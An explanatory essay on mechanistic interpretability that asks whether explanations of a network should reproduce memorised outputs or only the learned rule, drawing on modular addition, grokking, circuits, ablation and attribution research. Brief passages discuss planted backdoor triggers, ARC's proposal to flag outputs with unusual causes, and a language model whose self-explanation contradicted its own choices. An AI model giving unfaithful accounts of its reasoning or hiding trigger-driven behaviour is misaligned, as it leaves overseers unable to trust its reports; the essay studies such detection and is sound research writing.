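# Should an explanation of a neural network reproduce what the network memorised, or only the rule it learned?

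## What an explanation of a network is, and what memorisation means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the desired outputs, but nobody specifies the method it will use, so researchers have to recover that method afterwards. A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal computation that turns the network's inputs into outputs. Every such explanation simplifies, and researchers disagree about how much it may leave out, particularly whether it may omit answers that the network merely memorised.

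In an invented example, a network learns addition modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network trains on 3,831 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 30%. In 383 of those training pairs, a randomly chosen wrong answer replaces the right one. For example, (100, 20) is labelled 45. After training, the network returns the wrong answer it was taught for each of these 383 pairs and the correct answer for the other 12,386, including the 8,938 it was not trained on.

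Is "it adds modulo 113" an explanation of this network? The sentence correctly predicts the output for 97% of all possible inputs, including every input outside the training set. It mispredicts the output for (100, 20) and 382 other pairs, and a reader who had only that sentence would not suspect these exceptions.

The example slightly simplifies real experiments. The modulus and the 30% come from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on correct answers only. The wrong answers come from *To grok or not to grok*, in which Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of all pairs, with 35% of the training answers corrupted. They found that a network could score close to 100% both on the corrupted training set and on pairs left out of training.

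### Training data, held-out data and loss

The training data are the examples used to set the weights. Held-out data are examples that researchers keep back to test the network on inputs it was not trained on. Networks like the one above output a probability for each candidate answer, here 113 of them, and the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the desired answer. A common version, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the desired answer, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training data. Accuracy is a cruder score, the share of inputs on which the network's top answer is the desired one.

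Once some labels are wrong, "the desired answer" can mean either the label in the training set or the ground truth, which is the correct answer under the task's real rule. The invented network scores 100% on its training pairs by the first standard and 90% by the second. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) also put random wrong labels into addition modulo 113. They avoid the ambiguity on held-out pairs by putting errors only in the training set, which contains half of all pairs, and keeping the labels correct in the validation set (20%) and test set (30%).

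Generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Good held-out scores are the usual evidence for it, but Liu and Lu warn that in realistic tasks unseen examples often resemble the training examples, so a high score does not by itself show whether the network learned the true rule or found a shortcut. They chose modular arithmetic partly because it cleanly separates learning a rule from recalling individual training examples.

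A network has memorised a training example if it gives the taught answer because that example was in training, not because a learned rule produces it. Earlier research used the word for networks that fit randomised labels, and *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does too. Memorisation is easy to recognise when the labels are random. If a training example gives 45 as the sum of 100 and 20, a network that outputs 45 can't be following the addition rule, which indicates that the answer came from the training example.

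It is harder to tell whether a network memorised a correctly labelled pair. If it answers 7 to the training pair (50, 70), it may have added the numbers or stored the answer, and the output is the same either way. Networks do store correct answers. The ones that Nanda and colleagues trained reached 100% accuracy on their training pairs early on, while their accuracy on held-out pairs was still low, which means they had not yet learned a working method of addition. Held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. So the invented network memorised at least 383 pairs. Its outputs can't show whether it also memorised any of its 3,448 correctly labelled training pairs, and finding out requires looking inside the network.

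### Components and circuits

Researchers look inside a network by studying its components. The smallest are usually neurons, which each combine their inputs into one number. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers also treat two larger units as components. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks are layers of neurons. A component's activation is the number, or list of numbers, that it produces on a given input. Activations vary with the input even though the weights are fixed once training ends.

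A finished explanation exists for clean modular addition. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns the input numbers a and b into rotations about a circle and combines them. For each candidate answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The cosine is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network they studied most closely adds these cosines for five values of w, so that they reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. This explanation is far more specific than "it adds modulo 113", because researchers can check the steps it describes against activations, but both give the same answer for (100, 20), which is 7.

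Such an account usually comes with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. The researcher chooses what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five language models, which each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit made of heads can therefore differ greatly from a circuit made of neurons, even for the same model and task.

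The standard example of a known circuit is the one for indirect object identification, a small language task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and proposed a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its three main groups correspond to the three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others stop the final heads from attending to it, and the final heads copy the remaining name.

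The three-step algorithm never makes a mistake, so it does not predict the ones GPT-2 small makes. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, failing on about 700, and gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model completes the sentence correctly 79.7% of the time. This figure measures something different from the 99.3%, for which Wang's team compared only the two names and ignored every other word the model might have produced. The circuit is also messier than the algorithm. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the right answer, and speculated that these help keep the model from being confidently wrong.

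### Ablation, faithfulness and KL divergence

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and seeing how the output changes. Three replacement values are common. Suppose a neuron in the addition network has activation 5 on the pair (100, 20), an average activation of 2 over all pairs, and activation 3 on another pair drawn at random. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 2, and resample ablation replaces it with 3.

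The choice matters because the three interventions remove different things. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of a network rely on a component's usual level of activity, and zero may be far from that level. They instead used means computed over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the information that a head is passing on a name but remove which name it is. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a method for testing interpretability hypotheses and argues for resampling. The hypothesis is normally that a component carries no relevant information about the current input. Using an activation from a different input removes that information while staying within the range of values the network normally produces, whereas a zero or an average may be a value it never produces. Sometimes the conclusions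 are the same under different methods, as Li and Subramani found when they repeated their main zero-ablation experiments with means.

Ablation also gives a circuit a behaviour of its own. In the notation of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the circuit C of a model M computes

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C,

where "do" marks an intervention and ã is the replacement value. In words: run the model on input x, overwrite everything that is not in the circuit, and read the output. (Removing the circuit and keeping the rest is the opposite experiment, and shows whether the behaviour needs the circuit.) Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, or an explanation more generally, then matches the full network. It comes in degrees, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that the right measure depends on the use: a safety case may call for a perfect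 match on some inputs where other work can tolerate a loose one. A faithfulness score therefore means little until the measure and the ablation are stated with it.

Matching a network's outputs is also a weaker requirement than matching its method. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness. They call matching the method explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer.

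For comparing outputs directly, the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the network's distribution over answers y and Q is the circuit's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)),

summed over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note its practical appeal, which is that it applies to any task, since it needs only the two output distributions.

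A circuit can do badly on KL divergence but well on loss. Suppose that for the pair (100, 20) the network puts probability 0.99 on the taught answer, 45, and 0.01 on the true sum, 7, while a circuit that only adds puts 0.01 on 45 and 0.99 on 7. The KL divergence is then about 4.5, so the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour poorly. But its loss against the true sum is 0.01, much better than the network's 4.6.

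### Four kinds of behaviour that a tidy account may leave out

The 383 wrong answers are only one kind of thing that a simple description leaves out. Memorised wrong labels like these have no pattern, by construction, and each one traces back to a single training example, so they are easy to study in experiments. They are also unusual. As Doshi and colleagues point out, errors in real datasets come from biased annotation or ambiguous examples, and such errors may well have a pattern that a network can learn.

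A network can also memorise facts that are true. In one task, Hanna and colleagues give a model the words "Tirana, the capital of" and expect "Albania". No rule leads from the name of a capital to its country, so the model must have stored the connection. An explanation of the addition network becomes more accurate about arithmetic if it leaves out the 383 labels, but an explanation of a language model gets geography wrong if it leaves out the capitals.

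Systematic mistakes from shortcuts follow a rule, but not the intended one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide, and others that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such shortcuts also operate on new photographs, so the errors they cause are not memorisation, and because they are errors, they are not generalisation either. They may be easy to describe. For example, knowing that a model identifies fish by looking for fingers lets us predict failures on photographs it has never seen.

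A network's outputs can also contain unstructured noise, which is variation that follows no rule and can't be traced to any particular training example. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* mentions the extreme case, an untrained network with random weights, which still produces outputs. It also works through a milder case, a toy model in which one neuron stores two quantities and each slightly disturbs the other. The proposed explanation covers the two quantities and treats the disturbance as an unexplained error term. The test then replaces each input's error with the error from another, randomly chosen input. The average loss stays about the same, although the errors no longer match the inputs they came from. This procedure works only if the error is in fact unstructured.

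These are four different phenomena, and evidence about one does not settle questions about the others. For example, researchers might remove the random labels that an arithmetic network memorised and find that it still adds as well as before. That would not show that they could remove a language model's knowledge of capital cities with as little damage, or that a shortcut is safe to ignore.

Researchers disagree about what an explanation of a network has to match. It might be the ground truth, so that explaining a network means explaining how it gets the right answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this view when they make generalisation the thing to be explained. It might be the network's average score, the target preferred in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. Or it might be the network's own outputs, including the wrong ones, as Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding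 suggests by including the ability to predict behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". For the invented network, the explanation "it adds modulo 113" matches the ground truth completely but differs from the network's outputs on exactly 383 pairs. Whether it matches the average score depends on which pairs and labels go into the average.

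## Choosing what the explanation must match

Researchers can score an explanation only if it gives an answer for every input. Here, e(x) is the explanation's answer to input x, f(x) is the network's answer, and g(x) is the answer under the true rule. In the invented example, x is a pair of numbers, g adds them modulo 113, and f is the trained network. If the explanation is "it adds modulo 113", e and g are the same function.

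### Three targets, three formulas

With the ground truth as the target, the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the explanation gives the correct answer:

accuracy(e) = 1 − P(e(x) ≠ g(x)),

where P is the probability for an input drawn at random from whatever set the researcher tests on. With the average score as the target, the quantity to keep small is the difference between two average losses:

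gap(e) = | mean L(e(x), y) − mean L(f(x), y) |,

where y is the desired answer and L is the loss. With the network's own outputs as the target, it is the average distance between the two answers to the same input:

distance(e) = mean D(e(x), f(x)).

D can be the KL divergence when the outputs are probabilities. When the outputs are single answers, D can be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, so 1 − distance is the rate of agreement.

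The gap compares averages, so a mistake on one input can cancel a mistake on another. The distance can be much larger, because it compares e and f input by input and leaves no room for mistakes to cancel. If L only counts wrong answers, the gap can't exceed the distance, because e can be right where f is wrong (or the reverse) only if the two give different answers.

The explanation "it adds modulo 113" matches the true rule on every pair. It agrees with the network on 97.0% of all pairs, 90.0% of the training pairs and none of the 383 mislabelled ones. A researcher who tested the explanation only on held-out pairs would find no errors.

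The gap is measured here with the error rate as the loss. Over all pairs, scored against the true answers, the network gets 3.0% wrong and the explanation gets none wrong, a gap of 3.0 percentage points in the explanation's favour. Over the training pairs, scored against the training labels, the network makes no errors and the explanation disagrees with 10.0% of the labels, a gap of 10.0 points in the network's favour.

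Two rival explanations pull the targets further apart. Both attribute to the network the ability to add, together with a list of 383 exceptions. One list is correct. The other names 383 pairs from outside the training set, on which the network in fact adds perfectly well. Over all pairs, judged by the true answers, the scores are:

| Explanation | Correct under the true rule | Gap in error rate | Disagreement with the network |
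|---|---|---|---|
| It adds modulo 113 | 100% | 3.0 points | 3.0% |
| It adds, with 383 exceptions in the wrong places | 97.0% | 0 | 6.0% |
| It adds, with the 383 exceptions it was taught | 97.0% | 0 | 0% |

The explanation with the misplaced exceptions matches the network's average score exactly, but it is twice as far from the network's behaviour as plain addition. The explanation with the correct list of exceptions reproduces every output, which makes it less accurate than plain addition.

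Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this trade the fidelity–accuracy dilemma, with "fidelity" meaning agreement with the network. He was writing about an older line of research that turned trained networks into readable if-then rules, which were usually expected to have both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou objected that these goals conflict whenever the network gets a test input wrong, because rules that repeat the error lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity are therefore only as accurate as the network.

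He proposed judging the rules by their purpose. Only accuracy matters if the rules will replace the network, but rules meant to show how the network works should be judged only on their fidelity to it. In that case, rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees that there is no coherent halfway point and extends the argument to agents, which are systems that act repeatedly in an environment. He cites an experiment in which decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees imitated the programs with over 99.9% accuracy on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. Accuracy and crash avoidance can diverge partly because a single different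 action puts the car in a situation the original program might never have met, and the differences then compound.

### Idealisation: the case for the rule

Interpretability researchers may prefer an account of the rule because they think good explanations idealise, even though they usually want to understand a network rather than replace it, and Zhou's division seems to rule out that choice for them. An idealisation is a deliberate distortion that makes a theory simpler. Some critics object that simplified accounts of opaque AI systems must be false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has historically not demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and that natural scientists routinely distort their models on purpose. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanation can give an adequate understanding of a model without perfect fidelity,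 and even without using a similar algorithm.

Leaving out the invented network's exceptions distorts the explanation but makes it much shorter and easier to learn. "It adds modulo 113" is four words long, and anyone who can divide with a remainder can learn it in a minute. Including the exceptions means listing 383 pairs and their answers, or 1,149 numbers, and because the wrong labels are random, no pattern will shorten the list much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with this kind of compression. The equation of an idealised pendulum can replace a long table of its positions, whereas purely random observations contain no regularity to exploit. The four-word rule also explains why the network correctly answers all 8,938 pairs outside the training set, none of which the list of exceptions covers.

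Even a perfect match does not guarantee a good explanation. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the complete trace of a network's computation on an input, which reproduces every step and output. The trace meets their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, but they judge it neither concise nor illuminating.

The rule has a serious weakness as a target, because the formula for accuracy doesn't contain f. "It adds modulo 113" scores 100% as an explanation of the invented network, but it would score the same for a network that had learned nothing. Accuracy therefore can't be the whole test, and a defender of the rule has to add evidence that this network follows it, such as the match Nanda and colleagues checked between the cosine account and the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version is more careful than a bare preference for the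 true rule. They want to explain how a network generalises "and in which ways", which may not be the intended way, and they concede in a note that an ideal explanation may partly consist of memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics".

Whether an idealisation misleads depends largely on what its reader knows and wants. "It adds modulo 113, apart from some answers it memorised in training" is short but still includes the exception. Without that exception, an inspector looking for faults would not learn about them from the explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe simplified models as a teaching device that helps professionals learn to predict what a complex system will decide and, most importantly, how it might break. An account of the rule alone can help them predict the addition network's decisions, but not how it might break.

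### Average scores and actual outputs

Matching the average score suits someone who wants to know why a network performs as well as it does and doesn't need to explain particular answers. Bewley calls a match in average performance a completely valid objective for an agent, but warns that two agents can earn the same total reward by radically different behaviour. Redwood Research also argues that an explanation should not have to reproduce noise, meaning variation without structure. But the misplaced exceptions in the table show that an explanation can match the average exactly and still be wrong about 766 pairs.

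The case for matching the network's own outputs is strongest where failures matter, because an explanation of the network's successes need not explain its failures. The addition rule explains why the network is right about thousands of pairs it never trained on. It does not explain why the network answers 45 to (100, 20), because it leaves out whatever part of the network produces that answer. Anyone who uses the network will still get 45, not the rule's answer of 7. Bewley considers an explanation that generalises better than the network actively bad when the aim is to understand the network, because it may obscure the network's limitations. He also remarks that researchers would have much less reason to explain a network if they knew it matched the true function perfectly.

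Taken literally, this target is too strict, because the explanation would have to reproduce noise to the last decimal place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. Both choices depend on the explanation's purpose. They think an explanation that supports a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs high precision, while a cruder one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. In the invented example, the choice of precision is easy, since an explanation can leave out small differences in probability and still list all 383 wrong answers. In a language model, idiosyncratic memories are harder to distinguish from noise.

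### The same dispute over input attributions

Researchers had a closely related argument about input attributions, which divide the credit for a model's output among the features of its input (for a loan application, the applicant's age, income and so on). A popular method borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time in random order, and watching how the model's expected output changes with each. A feature's Shapley value is the average change at the moment it appears:

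φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features already revealed and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those are known. The controversy is about the features that remain hidden. The observational version fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The interventional version sets the known features by force and breaks their connection with the rest, so v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

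Suppose a model predicts a health risk from waist size alone, and body mass index (BMI) rises and falls exactly with waist size. For someone whose waist raises the prediction by 1, the interventional version gives waist a credit of 1 and BMI a credit of 0. The observational version gives each a credit of ½, because whichever feature appears first already reveals the other. BMI therefore gets credit for carrying information about the risk, even though the model never uses it.

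In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from four features. BMI was not one of them, but the observational values still gave it credit. Critics of the observational version consider such credit a mistake. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the observational version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland defended it for risk management, because the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data.

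Chen and colleagues answered that the choice depends on the application, and ran an experiment to support each option. In the first, on bank loans, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. In the second, on gene discovery, they took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others that were just as informative.

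Each experiment measured success in a way that assumed its own target. The loan test measured it by changes in the model's own output, and the gene test by recovery of the true causes. The experiments therefore can't show which target is correct, but they do show that an attribution suited to one target can be clearly worse for the other. Chen and colleagues concluded that attributions should be true to the model in most applications, where the purpose is to explain the model, and true to the data when the model is only a means of learning about the world.

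*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes that an explanation must choose between being true to the data and being true to the model. It argues that observational Shapley values are true to both, and splits each value into a direct effect of the feature and an indirect effect through features that depend on it. A reader could then see both effects in one explanation. The paper agrees that the right choice depends on the use, and prefers interventional values in court and observational values in a hospital.

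The attribution dispute closely parallels the question about memorisation, since a feature the model ignores can still be informative, just as 7 is the right answer to (100, 20) whether or not the network gives it. But the observational version still attributes the outputs of f, whereas measuring accuracy against g does not involve the network at all. An explanation that only states the true rule is therefore further from the model than any of the attributions in dispute.

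### Matching outputs and matching internal steps

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, a table of the network's 12,769 answers, including the 383 wrong ones, has perfect behavioural faithfulness because it matches every output. It lacks explanatory faithfulness because it implies that the network looks up every answer, when the network computes most of them.

An explanation can closely match a network's activations and still give a different answer. If the network gives 45 a score of 5.1 and 7 a score of 5.0, an explanation that swaps the two scores is off by only 0.1 on each but changes the answer from 45 to 7. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness the stronger condition, but their definition requires only that the activations "closely match". It would be stronger if the activations had to match exactly at every layer, because the final layer fixes the output.

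An account can also be right about every step it describes and still be incomplete. Suppose the invented network adds by combining cosines, and a separate set of neurons overrides the sum on the 383 mislabelled pairs. The cosine account then correctly describes part of what the network does even on (100, 20), but predicts the wrong output. Its failure on the mislabelled pairs is evidence that it leaves out another mechanism, not that the steps it lists are wrong. A researcher who checked only those steps might never notice the omission.

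### Which target each use needs

For a scientific account of a learned algorithm, the rule is a reasonable target so long as the explanation also matches the internal steps on the inputs where the network generalises. Researchers can leave out memorised exceptions if they state that these exist. Such an account supports a claim about the network, but Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, warn against treating it as a claim about the world. Even if a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, the model may not work the way the phenomenon does. Showing that it does requires outside evidence, such as an independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon. For modular addition this evidence is easy to get, because mathematicians can prove that the cosine method gives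 the right sum. For a model trained on medical data, a faithful explanation on its own gives researchers at most a hypothesis to test.

An explanation used to debug a wrong prediction must match both the network's output on that input and the steps that produced it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a developer who wants to find and correct a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature. An unfaithful explanation could hide the source of the error and lead the developer to make the wrong repair. The addition rule would be useless here because it gives the correct answer where the network gives a wrong one.

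After deciding what an explanation must match, a developer still has to choose how to measure the match. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures of faithfulness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Sufficiency measures whether the model stays confident when it sees only those words, and comprehensiveness measures whether its confidence drops when they are deleted. Suppose a film review contains both "excellent" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the model. An explanation that picks out only "excellent" gets a perfect score for sufficiency and zero for comprehensiveness. A developer will prefer sufficiency for finding which words could produce an error, and comprehensiveness for finding which deletions would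 fix it.

Predicting behaviour on related inputs calls for agreement with the network's outputs in the neighbourhood of a given case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea for the explanations that language models write of their own answers. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

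(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations scored between 11% and 37%. About 5% to 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models went wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had cited.

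For this use, an explanation can omit a random memorised label with little loss, because the addition rule still correctly predicts the answer for a held-out neighbour of (100, 20). But omitting a shortcut would make the explanation fail repeatedly.

Looking inside the model does not necessarily help with such predictions either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a transcript of unexpected behaviour and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change it. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcript. They caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that anyone able to run the model could have tested the edit directly. The result is still evidence against assuming that a tool improves predictions of a model's outputs because it reveals something about the internal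 steps.

Averages are close to useless when the training data contains a rare planted trigger. If a model has been trained to behave normally unless a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 test inputs, an explanation that omits the trigger still agrees with the model 99.99% of the time. Bewley notes that a fidelity score depends on which situations go into it, and that researchers may evaluate only those they consider interesting. With a planted trigger, however, nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. The requirement should therefore limit the largest distance between e(x) and f(x) over all possible inputs, rather than the mean distance. In the invented example, the addition rule fails this test because a single wrong pair is enough. A researcher can check all 12,769 pairs there but cannot check every possible input to a language model, so such a guarantee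 for a language model has to come from the model's internal steps.

If the worry is that a model recites private text from its training data, the true rule doesn't help. As with capital cities, no rule yields the answer, and the description "continues text plausibly" fits both a recited telephone number and an invented one. The explanation must match the exact output on the prompts that produce it. It must also trace that output to the training example, because a model could produce a short number by chance. If the aim is to delete the text from the model, the explanation must also locate the internal steps that retrieve it.

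The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. The plan is to explain the model's behaviour on a set of trusted inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new output. An explanation that matches only the model's outputs is not enough, because a normal-looking answer can come from an abnormal process. For example, the addition network recalls the answer 7 for (50, 70) instead of computing it.

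Leaving out memorised content is an advantage here. When an explanation covers only addition, the answer 45 to (100, 20) stands out because addition would not produce it. The same answer would pass as normal if the explanation included the list of 383 exceptions. This advantage depends on the choice of trusted inputs. If they include examples that the model memorised, a complete explanation of its behaviour on them has to count recall as a normal reason for an output, and a later output that comes from recall may no longer stand out.

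## Separating memorised from general computation in small networks

An explanation that covers only the rule is easier to defend if the rule and the memorised answers occupy different parts of the network. Researchers could then accurately describe the part that computes the rule and say where the memorised answers are. Modular addition is a good task in which to look for this division, because researchers already know in some detail how networks compute the rule.

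### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly k times. At frequency 14, leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°. These add up to 312.2°, which is the angle of both 120 and 7, because 113 steps always lead back to the starting point. Adding the angles therefore gives the remainder without a separate step.

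The network doesn't add the angles directly. Its embedding, a table of weights that turns each input number into a list of 128 values, supplies the sines and cosines of the two angles. The attention heads and neurons then multiply and combine these values, in line with two identities from school trigonometry (w stands for 2πk/113):

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

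The final weights turn these two quantities into a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score, called a logit, is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The answer with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

A single frequency leaves near-ties. At frequency 14, the number 112 sits only 3.2° away from 7, so its cosine is 0.998. The network gets round this by adding the cosines at five frequencies, because a wrong answer that comes close at one of them usually does badly at another. For the pair (100, 20), with all five weighted equally for simplicity, the cosines are:

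| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 104 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |
| 112 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |

Several measurements support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs). Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency does not. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies.

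The account is incomplete, although it is the standard example of a finished explanation. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Nanda's team showed that the sines and cosines of a + b are present in the neurons' activations, but not how the neurons compute them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) found that the account met a set of formal conditions for a valid interpretation, but tests that sorted the network's continuous values into a few simple classes indicated that the account does not fully capture the network's behaviour.

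### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used their account to follow the rule and the memorised answers separately during training. For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of waves, then deleted some of the waves and calculated the loss from the resulting logits.

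The restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do with only the addition method. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and is measured on the training pairs. The reasoning is that a memorising solution should be spread over many frequencies and so survive the removal of five, while the addition method should not survive it.

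The two measures divide the training run into three phases:

| Passes through the training data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

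The excluded loss helps determine whether a network computes or recalls the right answer to a training pair, which can't be determined from its outputs alone. After 1,400 passes, the network got its training pairs right without the key frequencies, so it was recalling the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, its training loss hardly changed, but it came to depend on those frequencies as it switched from recalling the answers to computing them.

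This inference assumes that memorised answers are spread across frequencies. The excluded loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how the network handles any particular pair. Calculating it requires knowing the key frequencies, which researchers find by analysing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The survey describes delayed generalisation of this sort as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this approach most completely.

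The test loss fell only during cleanup, well after the addition method had formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, so that the network keeps large weights only where they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Once addition works, the memorised answers still require weight but barely reduce the loss. In a run without weight decay, the network never generalised and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests the addition method never formed. According to the survey, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained the whole process as a competition between two circuits that differ in how efficiently they use weight. Their account correctly predicted a new effect, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it when training continues on too few examples.

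### When an explanation outperforms the network

At the end of training, the network's loss on held-out pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues then deleted all of the 12,769 waves in its logits except the 40 at the key frequencies, and the loss dropped by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. When they replaced the logits with the best-fitting sum of five cosines, the loss dropped to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the explanation predicted the sums slightly better than the network did. The four other networks improved similarly.

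The improvement is tiny in absolute terms. The network already answered almost every pair correctly, and from such a low starting loss, raising the right answer's logit by about 1.2 on every pair would produce the same 70% drop. The obvious interpretation is that the deleted waves were remnants of memorisation or other noise, and that the network gets its correct answers from the key frequencies. The opposite experiment supports this. When the researchers removed the sine and cosine directions for the five key frequencies from the neurons' combined output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would score by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

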